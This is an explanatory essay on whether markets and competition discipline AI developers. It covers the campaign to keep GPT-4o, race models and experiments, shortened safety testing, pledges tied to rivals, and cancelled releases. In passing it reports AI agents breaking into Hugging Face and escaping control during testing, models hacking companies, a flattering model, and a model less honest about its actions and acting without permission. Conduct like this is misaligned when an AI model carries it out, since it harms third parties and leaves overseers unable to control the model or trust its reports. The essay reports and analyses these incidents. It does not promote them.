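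Investors also seem to distinguish between AI risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure companies' exposure to different kinds of AI-risk news. The shares most exposed to the misinformation category earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least exposed, after standard adjustments. The paper links such news to greater attention from policymakers and clearer regulation, so investors may have responded more to expected rules than to the harm itself.

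A serious incident does not always drive customers away. OpenAI's revenue still grew rapidly in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Lower prices and better models may have hidden the loss of some customers, but any losses were too small to stop that growth.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, fared much worse. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended its permits, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. California acted before customers could decide whether to keep riding. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise found that companies in several such cases changed their products after pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

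### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Customers can also punish a company for making its product safer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed the company that April. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

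*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026, covering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

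Flattery was not one of Wu's categories, and people rarely ask for it explicitly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called a flattering model "objective", so some campaigners may have valued flattery without recognising it. Others missed a good writing partner or a patient listener. A psychologist interviewed for *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills. The campaign therefore shows demand for a model with a harmful trait, but not how much of that demand was for the trait itself.

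Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users complained about guardrails OpenAI had added to newer models to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to fight its removal, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern.

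The campaigners were a small minority. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because most users had no access to it. Even so, the company was willing to disappoint these customers once they were few enough. It also said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. A developer that responds to such demand has to make its chatbot warmer without also making it more flattering.

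The dispute also shows how hard it can be to switch to a competitor. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Users who had spent months building a relationship or a way of working with one model could not take it with them.

### Where market discipline should work

Market discipline works best when the buyer notices a harm, suffers from it and can switch suppliers. The table shows whether these conditions hold for several kinds of harm.

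| Harm | Does the buyer see it? | Does the buyer bear it? | Can the buyer switch? | Likely market discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent breaks a company's software | Usually soon | Yes | Often | Strong |
| A travel agency's chatbot misleads travellers | Once they complain | Partly | At some cost | Moderate |
| A chatbot flatters its user | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but may not want to | Weak or harmful |
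| A companion app exploits loneliness | Sometimes | Yes | With difficulty | Weak |
| A chatbot helps its user defraud a stranger | Yes | No | Yes, to one that helps more | Harmful |
| AI-written falsehoods spread through the news | Rarely | Only as one of millions | Switching would not help | Very weak |
| A rare catastrophe | Too late | Along with everyone else | Not in time | Very weak |

Businesses that buy AI for their own work should therefore get steadily more reliable products, because they notice errors and lose money on them, and many can try a rival's model on the same task. But the buyer is not always the person who sees the failures. According to Zou, employers or schools provide 72% of paid subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot, so an employee who distrusts it may have to persuade a purchasing department to replace it.

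Consumers can also switch assistants, and Zou found that 43% already use different ones for different kinds of task. Switching helps when an assistant is slow or obviously wrong, but not when people can't tell that an answer is bad. It makes matters worse when they prefer the harmful version.

In the fraud case, only someone other than the customer, such as a court, can make the developer pay for the harm.

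Buyers can learn little from experience about the risk of rare disasters. A company that runs a thousand tasks on a model will see about ten failures if one task in a hundred goes wrong. If one in a million goes wrong, the company will have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, and the model will look as safe as one that never fails. When a single failure could be a catastrophe, the buyer's satisfaction is almost no evidence of whether the developer has done enough to prevent it.

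## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

Customers can't easily tell how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe, but developers talk openly about the danger. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and examines why coordination is so hard. Its model is one of several in which every firm understands the danger and none acts out of malice, yet all may still go faster than they would like.

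### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

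Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

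(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams to a race makes it less safe, because each team is then less likely to win and has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by e. In a close race it drops nearly all its precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

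| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams make the race safer when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

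### What each of three labs leaves out

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. In the paper's model, three labs start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

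Suppose total risk would fall by about 3 percentage points if all three labs waited a month. With Gan's numbers, waiting changes a lab's expected payoff roughly as follows.

| | All three labs wait | One lab waits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | +3% | +1% |
| Later income | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Worse odds of winning the prize | 0 | −2.5% |
| Total | +2.75% | −1.75% |

If one of the three labs waits alone, it falls behind and prevents only a third of the risk, because the other two carry on. So no lab waits, even though all three would gain by waiting together.

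The lab leaves its rivals' gains out of this calculation. Its delay would give each of its two rivals 1% from the lower risk and 1.25% from better odds of winning the prize, or 4.5% in total. Subtracting the lab's own loss of 1.75% leaves a net gain of 2.75% for the industry.

In general, a lab is willing to wait a month on its own if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here V is the reduction in risk if every lab waits, N is the number of labs, and r is the cost of receiving income a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, V must be at least 8.25% for a lab to wait. This threshold would fall to 0.75% if a lottery awarded the prize, and to 0.25% if one rule bound all three labs. In the model, each further month of delay prevents less risk than the last, so the labs slow down until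 V falls to the relevant threshold.

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the risk they add but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize explains 91% or 39% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on the order of the calculation. Starting from the race, removing the reward for speed lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points. If the labs already count all the risk they add, removing that reward lowers it by only another 27 points. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the risk they add reinforce each other.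 A lab that counts only a third of the risk it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that risk, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring.

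Devoting more computing power to safety also has a limited effect if labs remain free to choose their speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by speeding up, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the model predicts that the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement from September 2026, will not slow the race.

### Where the 18 months come from

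The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions rather than findings. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the discount rate and the prize's share of the stakes. The model assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and Gan chose the value of κ to produce that result. Given these assumptions, the model shows how much a common rule would slow labs that already race this hard, and how much of their hurry would have to come from the prize.

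In the model, the common rule would nearly halt work on capabilities, with labs spending only about 1/1,700 of their computing power on it. If the rule could delay labs by at most 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47% risk of catastrophe.

Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down would only prolong the labs' exposure to danger, and they would not choose it whether they were racing or following a common rule.

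The rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff rather than the public's welfare. It leaves out customers who would benefit from better AI sooner and people outside the labs who would suffer in a catastrophe.

### Does another competitor make the race worse?

In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same pace as the common rule. When labs race, the model's probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competition increases the danger. In that paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed.

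When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each would expect a net loss if it succeeded. Suppose AI is worth 60 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for every firm, whether or not it had taken part. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 4 (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100). Three equal competitors would each expect to lose 28, because each has only a one-in-three chance of winning. But a firm that drops out while the other two run the same risk expects to lose 40, so it stays in the race.

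Extra resources always speed up development in this model, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The article also reports that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic, finding that with three labs, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize. If it is worth less, they speed up.

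*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors than Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, players compete by taking part in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but additional competitors make everyone less reckless. A merger from three labs to two would therefore reduce the danger in some models and increase it in others. A merger to one lab would end the race but create a monopoly.

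### When racing stops

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but beyond that point both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm is "pacing" if it keeps level with safety knowledge and "racing" if it goes at top speed.

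A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow down instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The firms' behaviour changes at these two thresholds, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard from racing, per unit of time | What can last |
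|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms give up less by matching the pace of faster safety research, so pacing can last at much lower levels of risk.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects to the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The middle row of the table supports this objection, because each firm prefers to pace if it expects its rival to. Trust would then be enough to slow both firms, though it would not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

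Pacing can still fail in this middle range. If the leading firm's AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the firm would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Secrecy can also undermine pacing, because a firm can build a lead with internal models before its rival finds out. Pacing lasts only if firms learn of each other's progress quickly enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another. When firms can respond, the same information lets them detect cheating.

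In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. If each learns this slowly, both would rather stop second, and they can end up racing until disaster, each because the other does. When the firms trust each other too little, this can be the only outcome. Faster detection has mixed effects, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

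The prospect of a worse disaster does not always make firms more cautious. In David Tan's model, a firm suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys the dangerous system, so the risk cancels out when the firm compares those two outcomes. Greater potential losses then widen the range of cases in which firms deploy AI despite expecting harm. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result because, in their model, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too.

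### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played online in pairs, and each ran a company, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

| Player's choice | Earnings if rival is Safe | Earnings if rival is Unsafe | Steps forward |
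|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Within a single round, playing Unsafe has no disadvantage. A player who chooses Unsafe over Safe earns 2.4 instead of 1.0 if the rival plays Safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. Either way, the player earns 1.4 more and moves half a step further.

The cost comes at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner could then lose everything, including earnings from earlier rounds, with probability

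risk = maximum risk × (number of Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no such risk. In a nine-round game, the average length, a player's expected earnings would be:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | Player is Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
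| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once turns a tie into a win, and the gain far outweighs the extra risk. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they tie again, and in the two riskier versions of the game they expect to earn much less than if both had stayed Safe.

The main analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before the experiment: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

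When the researchers later looked for other explanations, they found that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.048 that rose to 0.11 when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of earlier behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

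The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one.

### Language models in the same race

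*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Under the same incentives, the models varied widely, from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Some of the differences may come from misunderstanding the game. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22% of tests and calculated expected payoffs in only 17%. Giving it extra information about the payoffs and risks of each choice also raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%.

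Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using OpenAI models. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Falling behind therefore has no consistent effect on these models, and their choices are poor evidence of what company executives would do.

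### What if safety pays, or accidents stay private?

Most of these models treat safety as a handicap, but customers pay for some kinds of safety. In the three-lab example, a lab that waits a month alone loses 1.75% of its expected payoff. If a month of safety work won it business worth more than that, it would wait without a rule requiring it to. This is plausible for improvements in reliability that customers can notice, but less so for precautions against a catastrophe no customer has seen.

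Competition can also lead a firm to delay a release to learn from a rival's experience, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that rushed releases are more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Developers that build their models in similar ways would therefore have more reason to hurry.

The prize would still make the labs hurry if an accident ruined only the lab that caused it, though a common rule would do less good. In the example, waiting together would then lower each lab's risk by 1% instead of 3%, for a total gain of 0.75%. A lab that waited alone would still lose 1.75%, ignoring any advantage it might gain from a rival's ruin. In the experiment with people, the risk fell only on the person who took it, and more than half of the choices were still Unsafe.

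The size of the danger is the hardest input to defend. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the common rule reduces that risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 69% of the difference if Gan removes it first, 20% if second, and 44% on average. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, Gan can no longer reproduce the assumed research share, because labs would race harder than that share implies even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan also cites, give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though their questions are not specifically about development at full speed.

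If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn more when they all race than when they all slow down. A rule to slow them down would then go against their interests, so it could be justified only by the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

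## Has competition shortened safety testing and loosened pledges?

Models of racing predict that developers take less care when a rival is close behind. Checking this against a real release requires knowing how long the developer tested the model, when it released it, what a rival was doing at the time, and whether the rival's move changed the developer's plans. Reporters have found out a good deal about testing times and launch dates, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether a rival influenced them.

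A launch close to a rival's release proves little about whether competition affected the date, because AI companies release products so often. Suppose a developer has four large rivals, and each makes one notable release a month on a random day. The chance that at least one of those releases falls within two days of the developer's launch is 1 − (25/30)⁴, or about 52%. An internal message that moves a launch date and names a competitor would be far better evidence. Testimony from people who worked on the launch falls in between.

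The length of testing is also an imperfect measure of how carefully a company tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who watch 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and testers who watch 30,000 have a 95% chance. Software can run thousands of short tasks in a day, so a company with automated tests may learn more in a week than it once learned in months. Automation does much less to speed up studies with human volunteers, or the work of fixing a fault and retesting the model.

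### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for testing whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

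A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was long enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, but said it would allow more time in future.

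The two accounts are largely compatible. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was mainly about how the company treated its own procedure. The fallback reduced the danger if a week was long enough to find a problem and consider it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time for its review. The tests looked for catastrophic risks, so more time for them would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

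Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a competing release by a day, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Google presented new Gemini models on May 14, which fits that timing. But the Post's sources attributed the rush to a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and its report did not mention Google's launch. If Florida can produce messages showing that OpenAI moved the date because of a rival, GPT-4o will be the clearest known case of competition shortening a safety test.

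### Days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its 2023 release, while testers had days for o3, a new model built for longer reasoning. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper's sources attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the approach "reckless".

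OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates how much testing was shortened. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said it had spent those six months making the model safer and better aligned, which included much more than testing. OpenAI also knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from o3, which followed a similar model for which it already had tests. A fair comparison would look at the hours testers spent on each model and the questions they tried to answer.

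Automation is a weaker answer to the Financial Times's other findings. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning special versions of its models for dangerous tasks, to estimate what a determined criminal could do with them. The newspaper found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. The company had also run some tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions that developers continue to change before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models.

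METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini before their release that month. It described its evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have led to better performance from the models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR may therefore have underestimated what the models could do.

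Access did not keep shrinking after that. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. It studied whether the model could pose certain risks through its own capabilities, but did not assess alignment, misuse or persuasion. Four weeks may be enough to answer a few questions but still leave most possible dangers unexamined.

### Models that arrived before their safety documents

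At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later, on April 16. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. Calling the release experimental made little difference to users, who were exposed to the same model either way.

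xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took longer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a safety document on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public for launching without one. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside could see the results at the time. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

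When a company publishes its test results late, the public cannot check them before using the model, but the delay does not show that the tests were short or skipped. There is also little evidence that rivals caused these delays. OpenAI launched a popular image generator on the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there were so many launches that spring that the overlap is almost no evidence of a link. Competition, poor planning, or a belief that few customers would read the results could each explain why a company would not hold a finished model for three weeks while staff wrote them up.

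California has since made some of these promises enforceable. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within weeks, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI said it was complying with the law because it interpreted its framework as requiring those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating (Fortune, 2026). Companies write these frameworks themselves, so whether they have broken the law can depend on how they worded them.

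### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The state has yet to prove these accusations in court.

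According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

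*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general. Since July, he said, it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

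Pusateri's point about other labs has some support. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests, while running without the safety monitoring it applies to public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, told reporters in September that models inside AI companies often have not been through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He suggested that missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not say which ones.

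OpenAI said it deliberately left its safeguards off in the July test. That alone doesn't show haste, because testers have to remove the training or filters that make a model refuse in order to find the worst it can do. The more serious question is whether OpenAI isolated and supervised the model well enough to make up for the missing safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

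The complaint therefore concerns a different failure from the hurried tests of GPT-4o and o3. Critics wanted those models tested more before their public release. In the July incident, the models were experimental and the testing itself did the damage. Another month of the same tests in the same environment would have given the agents more time to escape, so the length of pre-release testing does not measure this risk.

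A win for the state may not show that competition was to blame, because a company can also put growth first when its founders are ambitious or its investors are impatient. Florida makes the connection more directly, blaming the harms it alleges on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", as quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. But this is also an allegation, and the case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

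The penalties in the California case depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every five minutes at its third-quarter rate. The court could count far more violations, such as one for every customer that OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, and either order could cost it much more.

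### Pledges that depend on rivals

Developers have been fairly open in their written policies about how competitors could affect their safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, lists the safeguards the company should have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not provide them. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, it wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

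Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025, writing that its use of its own safety framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI followed in April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, announcing that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

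Suppose three developers have safeguards that an expert would score at 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally powerful model with safeguards that score 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other three could lower theirs to 5, even though each would have preferred to stay at 8. OpenAI's last condition keeps its safeguards above the weakest developer's, but that developer still determines how far the others can lower theirs. The requirement to check the overall risk might stop them from going that far, but OpenAI would make that judgment itself, when being strict could cost it money.

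Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

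Anthropic's revision loosened its pledge to stop, and competition was only one of the reasons the company gave. It also said that its researchers had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could hardly provide the strongest safeguards alone. The revision also gave Anthropic new duties to inform the public, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

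Companies have also changed their policies without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions in most cases. The Financial Times had just found that these tests were missing for newer models. The companies may have been responding to competitors, a deadline or a reasoned view that the old rules were badly drawn, but they relaxed requirements at about the time when meeting them would have been awkward.

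### Releases that developers held back

Developers have also given up sales for safety. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the market that Anthropic could have entered first. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying the model needed more safety tests, and released it the following month. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

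On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

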